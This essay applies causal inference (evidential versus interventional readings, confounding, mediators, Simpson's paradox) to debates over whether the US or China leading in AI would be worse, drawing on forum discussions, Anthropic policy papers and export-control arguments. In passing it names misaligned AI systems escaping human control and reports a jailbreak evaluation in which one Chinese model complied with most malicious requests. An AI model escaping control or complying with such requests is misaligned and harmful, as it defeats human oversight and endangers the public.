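# Evidence and effect in arguments about which actor should lead AI

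## The difference between what a leader shows and what it causes

Much of the debate over AI policy is about who should be ahead. Some people want the United States to reach the most capable systems before China does. Others want a company that puts safety first to stay ahead, or want one government project to replace the competing companies. Leading, in these debates, means being ahead of every rival in the most capable AI, but people do not always say whether they mean a lead of a few months, a lead in computing power, or a lead that no rival ever closes.

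Most of these arguments rely on comparing futures. The sentence "the future looks worse if B leads", where B may be any country, company or project, combines two claims that are easy to mistake for one.

The claim that it would be worse for B to lead than for A to lead can be read in two ways. On the evidential reading, someone who didn't know the outcome would expect a worse future after learning that B had come out ahead than after learning that A had. On the interventional reading, making B lead would cause things to go worse than making A lead. A person can accept either reading and reject the other without contradiction, because learning that B leads also provides evidence about the kind of world in which B was able to lead. If B does well only when progress is slow, then B's success is a sign of slow progress, which may matter a great deal to how things turn out. If someone forced B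 into the lead, B's position would not be evidence that progress was slow.

The distinction is much older than the AI debate. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Druzdzel and Simon, 1993) explains it with a barometer. Anyone who knows how barometer readings go with the weather can predict either from the other without knowing which causes which. Causation matters once somebody moves the needle by hand, because that does not change the weather. The paper's policy example is a ban on foods high in cholesterol, proposed because cholesterol and heart disease go together in the data. Without knowing what causes what, a government can predict that people will eat less cholesterol under the ban, but not that fewer of them will fall ill.

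Leadership is like a university degree in that those who hold it have usually done something to earn it. In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) imagines an analyst betting on the lifetime earnings of a Mr Kane. In one case, the analyst has observed that Kane earned a degree through his own will and ability. In the other, the analyst has forced him to get one, whatever his ability. The sensible bet may differ between the two cases, because only the freely earned degree is evidence of Kane's talent.

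A forecaster wants the evidential reading, while a government deciding whether to help B would ordinarily want the interventional one, although evidential and causal decision theory disagree about some unusual cases. Much of the confusion comes from people using evidence they collected for a forecast to decide whether to help.

### Seeing and doing

The evidential reading is an ordinary conditional probability, P(good | B leads). Take all the ways the future might go, throw out those in which B does not lead, and ask what share of the rest are good. (Sorting futures into good and bad is crude, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

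The interventional reading needs a new symbol, P(good | do(B leads)). The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines it as an operation on a model. The model has one equation for each variable, which determines that variable's value from its direct causes and some background chance. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the others unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model. The model can also be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Replacing the equation for X then corresponds to deleting the arrows that point into X (*Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, 2026).

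*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) illustrates the operation with a firing squad. A captain signals the squad to shoot a prisoner or to release him. Bob, one of the riflemen, fires if and only if the captain signals to shoot. The other riflemen obey the signal too, so the prisoner dies if Bob fires or if the captain gives the signal to shoot. An onlooker who sees Bob hold his fire can infer that the captain chose release and that the prisoner is alive. Suppose instead that the captain orders the shooting and somebody grabs Bob's rifle. Bob doesn't fire, but the prisoner still dies. Grabbing the rifle cut the link from the captain to Bob, so the onlooker can no longer infer the order from whether Bob fires.

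The smallest useful graph for arguments about who should lead AI has three nodes: a world type, a leader and an outcome. A world type is a background fact other than the leader's identity, such as how soon powerful AI arrives or how hard it is to make safe. Arrows run from the world type to both the leader and the outcome, and from the leader to the outcome. Making B lead removes only the arrow from the world type to the leader.

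A world type that affects both who leads and how things turn out is a confounder. The traditional definition of a confounder was any earlier variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition fails because controlling for some such variables creates bias. They propose that a confounder is a member of some minimal set of earlier variables that together are enough to remove the confounding. When world type is the only earlier variable, the two definitions are equivalent.

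The gap between seeing and doing can be as large as one likes. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof for the extreme case, in which a hidden cause U sets both X and Y, with no arrow between X and Y. If U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy it, someone who sees that X is 1 can be certain that Y is 1, but someone who sets X to 1 leaves the probability that Y is 1 at p. The identity of the leader could likewise predict the future perfectly while having no effect on it.

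Usually the leader will make some difference, and the job is to separate that from the difference the world type makes. If the world type t is the only common cause, this is the formula:

P(good | do(A leads)) = Σₜ P(good | A leads, t) × P(t)

In words: work out how good the future would be with A leading in each type of world, then average over the types according to how likely they were before anyone knew who would lead. The ordinary conditional probability is an average of the very same quantities:

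P(good | A leads) = Σₜ P(good | A leads, t) × P(t | A leads)

The interventional and evidential readings differ only in the weights used to compute the average. The interventional reading uses P(t), while the evidential reading uses P(t | A leads), which gives more weight to the worlds where A tends to win.

### An example in which B looks better and does worse

Suppose, using invented numbers, that powerful AI is equally likely to come soon or late, and that either A or B will lead. B leads with probability 0.1 if AI comes soon and 0.4 if it comes late, perhaps because B started behind and needs time to catch up. Late arrival improves the odds under either leader because it leaves more time to make the systems safe. If AI comes soon, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 under A and 0.4 under B. If it comes late, the chance is 0.8 under A and 0.7 under B. B is therefore a slightly worse leader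 in either case.

It helps to imagine a thousand possible worlds and count.

| | B leads | A leads |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes soon (500 worlds) | 50 worlds, 20 good | 450 worlds, 225 good |
| AI comes late (500 worlds) | 200 worlds, 140 good | 300 worlds, 240 good |
| All worlds | 250 worlds, 160 good | 750 worlds, 465 good |

The chance of a good outcome is 160/250, or 0.64, given that B leads, and 465/750, or 0.62, given that A leads. Learning that B leads is therefore slightly better news than learning that A does.

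If B led in all thousand worlds, 200 of the 500 soon worlds and 350 of the 500 late worlds would have good outcomes, a rate of 0.55. If A led in all of them, the counts would be 250 and 400, a rate of 0.65. An adviser who read the bottom row of the table and recommended putting B in charge would have lowered the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points.

The bottom row is correct. AI comes late in 80% of the cases where B leads and 40% of the cases where A leads. Late arrival is worth 0.3, so the difference in timing gives B an advantage of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. B's real disadvantage as a leader is 0.10, so B comes out 0.02 ahead.

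Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because each overall figure is a weighted average of the subgroup figures, and the two sides of the comparison use different weights. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) traces this explanation to Blyth in 1972.

A full reversal takes fairly strong confounding. If B's chance of leading in late worlds is lowered from 0.4 to 0.3, the evidential figures become 0.625 for B and 0.631 for A, so the evidence again slightly favours A. The interventional figures stay at 0.55 for B and 0.65 for A, because the adjustment formula does not include the chance that B leads in a given type of world.

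Confounding can also exaggerate a real difference. Suppose B leads with probability 0.4 if AI comes soon and 0.1 if it comes late, and everything else is unchanged. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.46 if we learn that B leads and 0.68 if we learn that A leads. B's leadership causes 10 points of that 22-point gap. A debater who cited the whole gap would be right that B is the worse leader but would overestimate how much is worth giving up to keep B from leading.

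### Which variables to hold fixed

The example assumed that timing influences who leads. Suppose instead that the leader influences the timing. B might be a slow and methodical builder, so that powerful AI tends to come late because B is in front. Every number in the table could stay the same, but timing would now be a mediator, meaning that the choice of leader affects it and it affects the outcome. If nothing else confounds the comparison, making B lead also tends to delay powerful AI, and the interventional figures are 0.64 for B and 0.62 for A, which reverses the right decision.

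Counting alone cannot settle which story is true, because the answer depends on a causal assumption that has to come from outside the data. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) illustrates this with a table of 850 patients who received one of two treatments. Treatment 0 succeeded slightly more often overall, in 56% of cases against 54%. When the patients are split by a third variable, treatment 1 does better in both groups, by 50% to 25% and by 90% to 80%. If the third variable is a trait that the patients already had, and it influenced which treatment they got, the adjusted figures are the ones to use, and they put treatment 1 ahead by 64% to 44%. If the treatment itself moves patients from one group to the other, and nothing else interferes, the overall figures are the ones to use, and treatment 0 is slightly better.

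Holding a mediator fixed can be the right way to answer a narrower question, namely how much difference the cause makes when the mediator has a given value. Pearl calls this difference the controlled direct effect. In the slow-builder story, B's controlled direct effect is a loss of 10 points at either date, while the total effect of putting B in front is a gain of 2 points. Both figures are correct. A person who says that "for any given timeline" A would be the better leader has stated the controlled direct effect, and still needs to explain how A's leadership would affect the timeline.

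A selection effect can also mislead, even without a common cause. It is a pattern that appears because someone looks only at certain actors, such as the winners. Suppose there are a hundred laboratories (the numbers are again invented). Half are skilled and half are careful, and the two traits are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 25 laboratories. Skilled laboratories reach the frontier, and so do careless ones, by cutting corners. That puts 75 laboratories at the frontier. All the careful ones there are skilled, because careful laboratories need skill to reach it, but only half of the careless ones are. A journalist who visited only frontier laboratories would report that care and skill go together, even though they are unrelated across all one hundred.

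Statistical adjustment can mislead in the same way as a journalist's itinerary. If two unrelated facts both affect some variable, holding that variable fixed makes them look related, which is why VanderWeele and Shpitser warn about controls that create bias. "Control for everything" is therefore bad advice, and choosing controls requires knowing, or at least assuming, what causes what.

### When the two readings agree

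The distinction often makes no difference, so there is no need to raise it every time somebody says "if B leads". The two readings agree when nothing affects both who leads and the outcome. Pearl's graphical test for this, the second of the three rules of the do-calculus, is to remove the arrows that run out of the leader, so that leadership has no consequences, and then check whether who leads is still associated with the outcome. Any association that remains is confounding, and if there is none, observing that B leads and making B lead give the same answer.

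The evidential and interventional figures also agree when chance picks the leader. Suppose a lottery gave B a 25% chance of leading whether AI came soon or late. The evidential figures in the example would then be 0.55 for B and 0.65 for A, the same as the interventional ones. This is why medicine relies on randomised trials. Nobody is going to hold a lottery for the leadership of AI, and history is a poor substitute. Balke and Pearl explain why in the case of taxes. Governments raise and lower taxes in reaction to economic indicators and political pressures, so past data on what followed a tax change mix the effect of the tax with the effects of whatever prompted it. Past data on technological leadership have the same problem, because countries and companies do not take the lead at random.

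The remaining option is adjustment. Within the soon worlds of the original example, A does better than B by 0.5 to 0.4 on either reading, because once the timing is known, the leader's identity provides no further evidence. The standard test for an adequate set of controls is the back-door criterion. According to *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, the set must contain nothing that the cause affects, and it must block every path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. One sufficient set, according to *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*, is all the direct causes of the variable whose effect is being estimated.

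It is hard to list every direct cause of who leads in AI. The causes presumably include chips, money, talent, electricity, luck and the willingness to take risks, and several of these plausibly also affect the outcome in ways other than through who leads. There is also no simple way to check that the list is complete. VanderWeele and Shpitser note that confounding mostly cannot be tested empirically without further experimental data or strong assumptions.

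It is sometimes possible to identify a cause without an experiment. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that some inherited constitution might dispose people to both. No trial could settle the matter. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, recount that trends over time decided the argument. Lung cancer had risen sharply within a few decades, and a genetic disposition could not have spread that fast, so something new in the environment had to be responsible. Such trends are a weak kind of evidence, but they were enough here because they ruled out the rival explanation.

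People who argue about AI can try the same method, but with far less data. Researchers could compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers, whereas there will be at most a handful of contests to build the most capable AI, and nobody has yet seen how one ends. The probabilities in the formula are therefore somebody's judgements, but the formula can help check them. A person who thinks the future is worse under B can ask whether it is still worse when A and B face the same timeline and the same technical difficulty. If the answer changes, the original judgement was partly about timelines or difficulty. A conditional betting market, in which bets count only if B leads, does not require bettors to make this comparison.

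### Why "make B lead" is not yet an action

Nobody can directly carry out do(B leads), although the discussion so far has treated it as something a person could do. A government can only take concrete actions, or levers, such as paying for B's computers, stopping A from buying chips, or pushing B's rivals to merge with it. Different levers can put the same actor in the lead but otherwise have very different effects on the world.

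Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for years, mainly using the example of obesity. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined. Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, quotes their reasoning at length in order to reject it. Their argument concerns an assumption called consistency. To learn from observation what would happen if everyone had a body mass index of 20, a researcher has to assume that people who already have that index show what would happen to others who were brought to it. But exercise, diet and liposuction could each bring a person to an index of 20 and may have different effects on how long that person lives. On this view, "how many deaths does obesity cause?" has no answer until someone specifies the intervention. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* adds that even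 "had there been no obesity" is ambiguous, because losing weight from the waist seems to affect the heart differently from losing it from the hips.

The same thing happens with leadership. Go back to the original example, in which the leader and the timing contribute separately, so that the chance of a good outcome is always

0.5 + 0.3 × P(AI comes late) − 0.1 × P(B leads).

If nobody intervenes, B leads with probability 0.25 and the chance of a good outcome is 0.625. Several interventions could each raise B's chance of leading from 0.25 to 0.45. Their effects on timing are also invented.

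| What someone does | P(B leads) | P(AI comes late) | P(good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Changes the leader and nothing else | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.605 |
| Subsidises B, and A speeds up in reply | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.575 |
| Withholds supplies from A, which slows the whole field | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.635 |

All three interventions help B equally. The subsidy does more than twice the harm of the pure change of leader, while withholding supplies from A leaves the world better off than doing nothing, even though B is the worse leader. Someone else could reasonably reverse the signs of the side effects, since an actor cut off from supplies might respond by taking more risks. But side effects don't have to be large to outweigh the effect of changing who leads.

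Merging B with its rivals does not fit into the table, because the figures of 0.4 and 0.7 describe B without a merger. After absorbing two competitors, B would have different staff, different owners and fewer rivals, so there is no particular reason to expect the old figures to apply. The length of the lead raises a similar problem, because a three-month lead and a permanent one are different treatments, even though both are called a lead.

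Pearl argues that the effect of obesity is still well defined. In his view, do(obesity = x) describes an ideal intervention that sets obesity to x and changes nothing else directly, whether or not anyone can carry it out. Researchers who want to know the effect of a particular way of changing obesity can define a separate quantity for it. Pearl compares obesity to smoking. A law can stop cigarette advertising, but no law can directly stop people from smoking. Scientists still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because that knowledge holds across countries where advertising works differently and is relevant to every anti-smoking policy. For example, if smoking were harmless, cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer.

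Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, shows how to join the ideal effect to a real lever I. In the simplest case I affects the outcome only through X, and X and the outcome share no hidden cause. Then

E(Y | do(I)) = Σₓ P(x | do(I)) × E(Y | do(x)).

The first factor is how much the lever changes X, and the second is the effect of X. The second factor also limits the impact a lever can have through X, so any impact beyond that limit must come from side effects. In the table above, changing only the leader causes a loss of 2 points. The subsidy causes a loss of 5, so the other 3 come from the faster timeline.

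This seems the right way to settle the dispute for AI policy. "Would B be a worse leader than A?" is a meaningful question, and the answer is useful, because if the leader's identity made no difference, nobody should give anything up merely to change it. But the answer covers only part of what a policy to change the leader would do. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made this objection to Pearl, arguing that people who evaluate a policy generally want to know everything that would change if it were really put in place. Pearl replied that the do-calculus can handle such compound interventions if somebody describes them in the model, but people arguing about who should lead AI hardly ever do.

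Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out that the demand for precision can always be taken further. Hernán and Taubman considered "an hour of strenuous exercise a day" precise enough, but running and boxing may affect mortality differently, and so may sprints of 100 and 200 metres. Applied strictly, the demand would rule out every causal question. Vandenbroucke and colleagues also offer high blood pressure as a counterexample. It has several causes, and doctors treat it with drugs that work in quite different ways, yet lowering it generally helps people whichever drug is used, so the blood pressure itself seems to matter more than how it is lowered.

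The question is then whether leading in AI is more like blood pressure or obesity. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a sensible test, which is to assign people at random to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If their health improves to a similar degree under all of them, the weight loss itself is probably the cause. Nobody can run that trial on AI developers, but a rough substitute is to ask whether a conclusion about B holds under different ways of changing who leads. I guess that leading in AI is much more like obesity, though my guess is a poor basis for policy. The available ways of changing who leads all affect the speed of development, the number of rivals or the hostility between them, and each of these could easily matter as much as who leads.

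Naming the lever also shows which common causes to worry about. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases*, a study of weight loss in Belgium, acknowledges that a vaguely specified intervention makes it hard to choose the confounders. The common causes of a subsidy are easier to list than those of "B leads", which could be almost anything. For instance, a government is more likely to subsidise its own developers when it believes that powerful AI is close, so a run of bad outcomes after subsidies might be partly due to short timelines rather than the subsidies.

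## The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one

In Western debates, the most common claim about AI leadership is that the future will go worse if China leads than if the United States does. People who agree on this can fear different things. Some fear a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals that nobody intended escape human control, and they think Chinese developers would do less to prevent one. Others assume that humans will stay in control and worry about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the technology. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, an October 2025 discussion on the website LessWrong, one participant complained that the same people had cited takeover in some settings and Chinese values in others.

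OscarD (2025) argues more carefully than most that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one. His essay, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, was posted on 22 October on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He is not American, and he asks whether he favours the United States only because of his friends and background. He concludes that an American lead is better, and that this supports the existing policy of denying China computing power for AI. But some of his reasons for expecting a worse future under a Chinese lead do not support trying to prevent that lead.

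### Reasons about China and clues about the race

Two of OscarD's reasons concern the effects of Chinese leadership. He thinks far fewer people in China than in the West deeply understand the danger of misaligned superintelligence, so a leading Chinese project would put less work into preventing an AI takeover. He also thinks a future under the party would miss out on moral progress, because he credits the West with most of the moral innovation of recent centuries and expects liberal societies to be better at taking strange new ideas seriously. Ordinary welfare might still be fairly high, and he tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than China has today, since a government that nobody can overthrow has less to fear from dissent, though he admits that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control. But if civilisation spreads through the universe, the difference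 between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous.

OscarD then argues that because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. He is treating the lead as evidence of what happened before it. The same argument would apply to France, because a French lead would also suggest that America's advantage had collapsed and that the race was tight, whatever the merits of the French government.

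OscarD's remark about centralisation is another clue, though it favours China. He reasons that if China leads, the state has probably brought the country's AI developers under central control, which could reduce racing among them and leave more room for safety work. He expects this benefit to be weak, and it would be missing if somebody handed the lead to China as it is today, with several laboratories competing. But his sentence also fits the possibility that leading would cause the party to take over the laboratories, in which case centralisation would be a mediator.

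He considers war as well and reaches no conclusion. A country that is far behind might accept its position, or it might become desperate.

People rarely notice when they mix effects with clues, but one participant in the LessWrong thread did. This participant thought a Chinese win would be worse than an American one, and guessed that about two fifths of the difference would come from a higher risk of misaligned takeover and three fifths from a worse future if no takeover happened. The participant added that the split depends on what one means, because China winning is correlated with the two countries being close, which is probably correlated with more racing and so with more takeover risk.

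That qualification could change the split a lot. If the total harm is 10 units, with 4 from takeover, and 3 of those 4 are due to the closeness of the race (an invented share), then putting China in front without changing the race would do 7 units of harm, only 1 of them from takeover. This would remove most of the case against a Chinese lead for somebody who opposed it mainly because of takeover, but it wouldn't weaken an objection based on the party's values.

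### A wide race and a close one

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the race is wide with probability 0.7 and close with probability 0.3. In a wide race, the leader could pause for some months and still be ahead. China leads with probability 0.02 if the race is wide and 0.4 if it is close. In a wide race, the chance of a good outcome is 0.70 if the United States leads and 0.65 if China leads. In a close race, those chances are 0.45 and 0.40. With these numbers, ten thousand possible worlds look like this.

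| | China leads | United States leads |
|---|---|---|
| Wide race (7,000 worlds) | 140 worlds, 91 good | 6,860 worlds, 4,802 good |
| Close race (3,000 worlds) | 1,200 worlds, 480 good | 1,800 worlds, 810 good |
| All worlds | 1,340 worlds, 571 good | 8,660 worlds, 5,612 good |

The chance of a good outcome is 0.43 given that China leads and 0.65 given that the United States leads, a gap of 22 points. But whether or not the race is close, the chance is only 5 points lower with China in the lead. If only the leader changes and the width of the race stays fixed, the chances are 0.575 for China and 0.625 for the United States. The other 17 points arise because the race is close in 90% of the cases where China leads, compared with 21% of the cases where the United States leads. Treating the 22-point gap as the effect of changing only the leader therefore overstates the harm more than fourfold.

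### How China would get in front

The 5-point figure holds only if the gap between the two countries is settled before anyone intervenes, which is false for most real policies. China is behind, so the obvious way to put it in front is to help it catch up, for instance by selling it more chips, and that makes the race close. Closeness is then a mediator, so any damage it causes is part of the policy's effect.

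If China caught up in every world where it would have been far behind, the race would always be close. China would lead in 40% of worlds instead of 13%, and the chance of a good outcome would fall from 0.62 to 0.43. Of that 19-point drop, 17.5 points come from the close race and just over 1 from China leading more often. An adviser who used the 22-point gap to predict the harm of letting China catch up would be nearly right about the amount of harm but wrong about its cause. Most of the harm would happen even if the United States always stayed narrowly ahead.

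The best-known American supporters of a lead over China make this argument about closeness. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments could become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. In an interview for ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Jordan Schneider asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how he could support export controls after years of warnings about racing. Amodei said the two positions are compatible, partly because if the two countries are equally matched at every stage, it will make rational sense for both to keep pushing the technology.

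Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the causal mechanism is plausible regardless of who describes it.

The example's main lesson rests on an assumption about how China would behave if it led. The example gives a wide Chinese lead a 0.65 chance of a good outcome, much better than the 0.45 for a narrow American lead. Most people who worry about close races would probably reject that ranking. They could say that a wide lead is only useful if the leader uses it to work on safety, and that China wouldn't. If so, the chance of a good outcome with a wide Chinese lead might be no better than 0.45. Changing only the leader would then lower the chance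 of a good outcome by 19 points instead of 5, which is not far below the new evidential gap of 24.

### What Chinese developers do while they are behind

Nobody has seen how China behaves as the leader in AI, so the available evidence is about how it behaves as a follower, and some of it is unfavorable. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common technique for getting around safeguards, one from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

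Participants in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion from April 2025, looked at institutions instead. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and USG is the US government.) One asked where the Chinese equivalents of the British and American government AI safety institutes were, whether any Chinese laboratory had published safety plans as detailed as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and whether anyone had resigned from a Chinese laboratory in protest at its safety policies. Another replied with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which describes a Chinese discussion of AI safety that sometimes extends to human extinction, though it is much less prominent than the American one.

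Some of this might change if China led. OscarD concedes that part of the difference in safety work reflects the West's general lead in AI research rather than a deep cultural difference. A laboratory with less capable models has less to test, and one with few chips may be unwilling to use them for testing. Anthropic's own theory that competitive pressure makes developers careless implies that some of the carelessness comes from a developer's position in the race. But American laboratories are in the same race and did far better on the malicious requests, so the closeness of the race can't be the whole explanation.

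A fairer comparison would set Chinese laboratories beside American ones that are equally far behind, or beside the leading American laboratories when their models were about as capable. The market for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is another possible test because Chinese developers already lead it. Anthropic cites an assessment of one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. This suggests that leading does not by itself make a developer careful, but the evidence is weak because companies often give models away when they are behind and want users.

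There are also reasons to think China would be more cautious. The person who started the October thread thought governments would eventually have to shut down or take over popular and profitable AI projects, and could not say that the United States was the country most likely to do so. Joseph_Chu, replying to OscarD, mentioned an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described meeting a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of AI takeover very seriously. Hinton felt that China was more likely than the United States to act on that danger.

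One argument against this claim can start from the Chinese Communist Party's least attractive trait, its determination to stay in power. An uncontrolled superintelligent system would threaten any government, and this one already supervises its companies closely and tolerates few rivals to its power. On this view, the party's critics have the most reason to trust it to stop a rogue AI. Two recent decisions seem to fit. Beijing refused Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States lifted its ban on selling them to China, which put the growth of China's own chip industry ahead of the fastest route to better models. The Chinese government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies want to replace with AI, and such rulings make AI less profitable. American companies, meanwhile, ignored the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful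 systems.

China also made these decisions while it was behind in AI, so they deserve the same suspicion as the safety record. The government may have refused chips only because it expects powerful AI to arrive late and wants to make its own chips by then. The rulings show concern about unemployment, not about takeover.

The restraint may also be part of the reason China is behind, since a country that turns down better chips has chosen to go more slowly, at least for a while. If China took the lead anyway, one likely explanation would be that its government had come to see AI as more urgent, so a Chinese lead would be some evidence that the restraint had ended. If somebody could instead give China the lead without changing its government's outlook, which would be hard while that government refuses the chips, the restraint might survive.

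Motives are probably a better guide than habits. The party wanted control before large language models existed, and it would presumably still want it if its laboratories took the lead. But to control an AI system, someone also has to notice that it is dangerous and tell the people who can stop it. A participant in the April thread argued that censorship and state control of the media make the world less likely to learn of warning signs or reckless decisions in China, and cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. An engineer there would have to report a problem privately to officials and hope they would listen. The American system gives whistleblowers more ways to be heard, but it has not yet shown that it would act on their warnings.

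The evidence therefore supports a modest version of OscarD's claim. Chinese laboratories do less safety work today, and some of the difference would probably remain if they led. China's government might be more willing to stop a project it knew to be dangerous, but less likely to learn of the danger in time. From this evidence, it is hard to give a confident numerical estimate of what China would do with a wide lead.

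### Whose values a lead would spread

The argument from values depends on a much longer lead than the argument from safety does. A lead of a few months may allow extra testing, but it will not settle a civilisation's values unless the leader can turn it into lasting control. OscarD says that dominance in AI could give China such control, but would not necessarily do so. Anthropic describes a continuing contest over the rules and norms for AI rather than a race with a finish line. Someone who thinks leadership will keep changing hands should give the leader's values less weight than OscarD does.

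Values can also change with a country's circumstances. OscarD thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, which could matter greatly if the far future contains vast numbers of animals or digital minds. In a footnote, he raises the possibility that concern for animals comes with wealth and that China has not been rich for long enough. If so, leading in AI could remove the difference by making China richer. His comparison with Taiwan is more useful. Taiwan shares China's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions, and he judges that it does much better on liberalism and pluralism. Since the two have broadly similar cultures but different systems of government, this suggests that the system is responsible. But they also differ in wealth, and Taiwan is only one case.

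Wei Dai, in a reply to OscarD, objected that the West also has more of the moral views that OscarD would find most repellent, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. Dai doubted that Western government would keep its present form once very powerful AI arrived, and said he might even slightly prefer a future dominated by the Chinese party, despite his family's history with it. David Althaus answered with a survey of more than a thousand people in several countries, in which 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. A member of the survey team replied that the main results held even without the filters for inattention.

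Even if the survey is right, it covers ordinary people, and the claim is about whoever would control the AI. In China that would probably be a handful of party leaders. In the United States it could be an elected government, a company or a faction that no one has surveyed.

Both sides also use present behaviour to predict how the wealth from AI would be distributed. Joseph_Chu argued that a party which is at least nominally communist is more likely to share the benefits of AI than the owners of American AI companies. In the April thread, someone pointed out that Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls welfarism, and has resisted the consumer stimulus that Western governments use in recessions. The same person thought that American politics could change quickly if AI upended most people's livelihoods, because voters would have several elections in which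 to change course. China's leadership has radically changed its outlook more than once in the past century, so its present views may not last either.

Anthropic makes a more concrete argument. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI may remove that dependence. In Xinjiang, Anthropic notes, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance on a scale that people alone could not manage. This is the strongest part of the case about values because it identifies something that AI would change and applies to a government that already intends to conduct mass surveillance.

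A government can have dangerously capable AI without leading. The Chinese Communist Party does not need the best model in the world to watch its own citizens, and a year-old system may be good enough. Leading matters more for military power and for the surveillance systems that China sells to other governments, because those buyers compare products. Democracies could also misuse AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. If they ignore that advice, an American lead will be worth less than people now expect.

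### Three to six months behind, or six to twelve

A participant in the April thread objected to the whole comparison, writing that people very rarely get to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. The more accurate choice, in this person's view, is between China getting AGI 3 to 6 months after the United States and getting it 6 to 12 months after. A policy would then change only the length of the American lead.

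The objection seems right about most decisions Western governments face in the near future. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American systems were at least several months ahead, and its main evidence for a durable advantage is a large gap in computing power. It recommends ways to lengthen that lead and thinks quick action might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper's unfavourable scenario is bad partly because China gets close to the frontier, whether or not it overtakes the United States.

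If America leads in either case, the difference between a Chinese leader and an American one is irrelevant, and most of the arguments above stop mattering or matter in a different way. The question becomes how valuable a few more months of lead would be. OscarD argues that a country a year ahead can take a three-month break for safety work and keep its lead, while a country one month ahead cannot. Similarly, a participant in the October thread supported policies that favour America because a larger lead would let the United States spend time on safety without needing China's cooperation. The participant ranked this reason somewhat above the difference between the two governments. Another participant thought that a larger lead would also make American laboratories more willing to agree to a pause, and China more willing to accept an international ban.

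All of this depends on the leader using the extra time, and OscarD says that whether the United States would do so is another question. In the earlier example, a wide race was 25 points better than a close one for either leader. If American companies went just as fast with a 12-month lead as with a 3-month lead, that benefit would largely disappear, and the wider lead would do little more than protect them from being overtaken.

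Export controls could even make a leader more careful than the size of its lead alone would suggest. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If they depend heavily on copying American models, they will have less to copy when American laboratories slow down, so a pause would shrink the leader's advantage by less than the length of the pause. That dependence also weakens the usual excuse for refusing to pause, which is that China would overtake the United States.

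## How far chip exports and safety rules change who leads

Opponents of AI safety laws also commonly argue that such laws would let China overtake the United States. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models before release. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

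Arguments like this depend on how much the policy changes who leads and how much the leader matters. These match the two factors in Pearl's formula for a real lever. Even someone certain that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe therefore needs to know how much the bill changes the chance of that lead.

### What a safety bill costs and what chip sales cost

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quantified the first link in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025). He starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he takes to be worth a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the cost of that year's main safety proposals: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal plan by Dean Ball. These would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their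 models could help cause mass casualties, report bad results to the government and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

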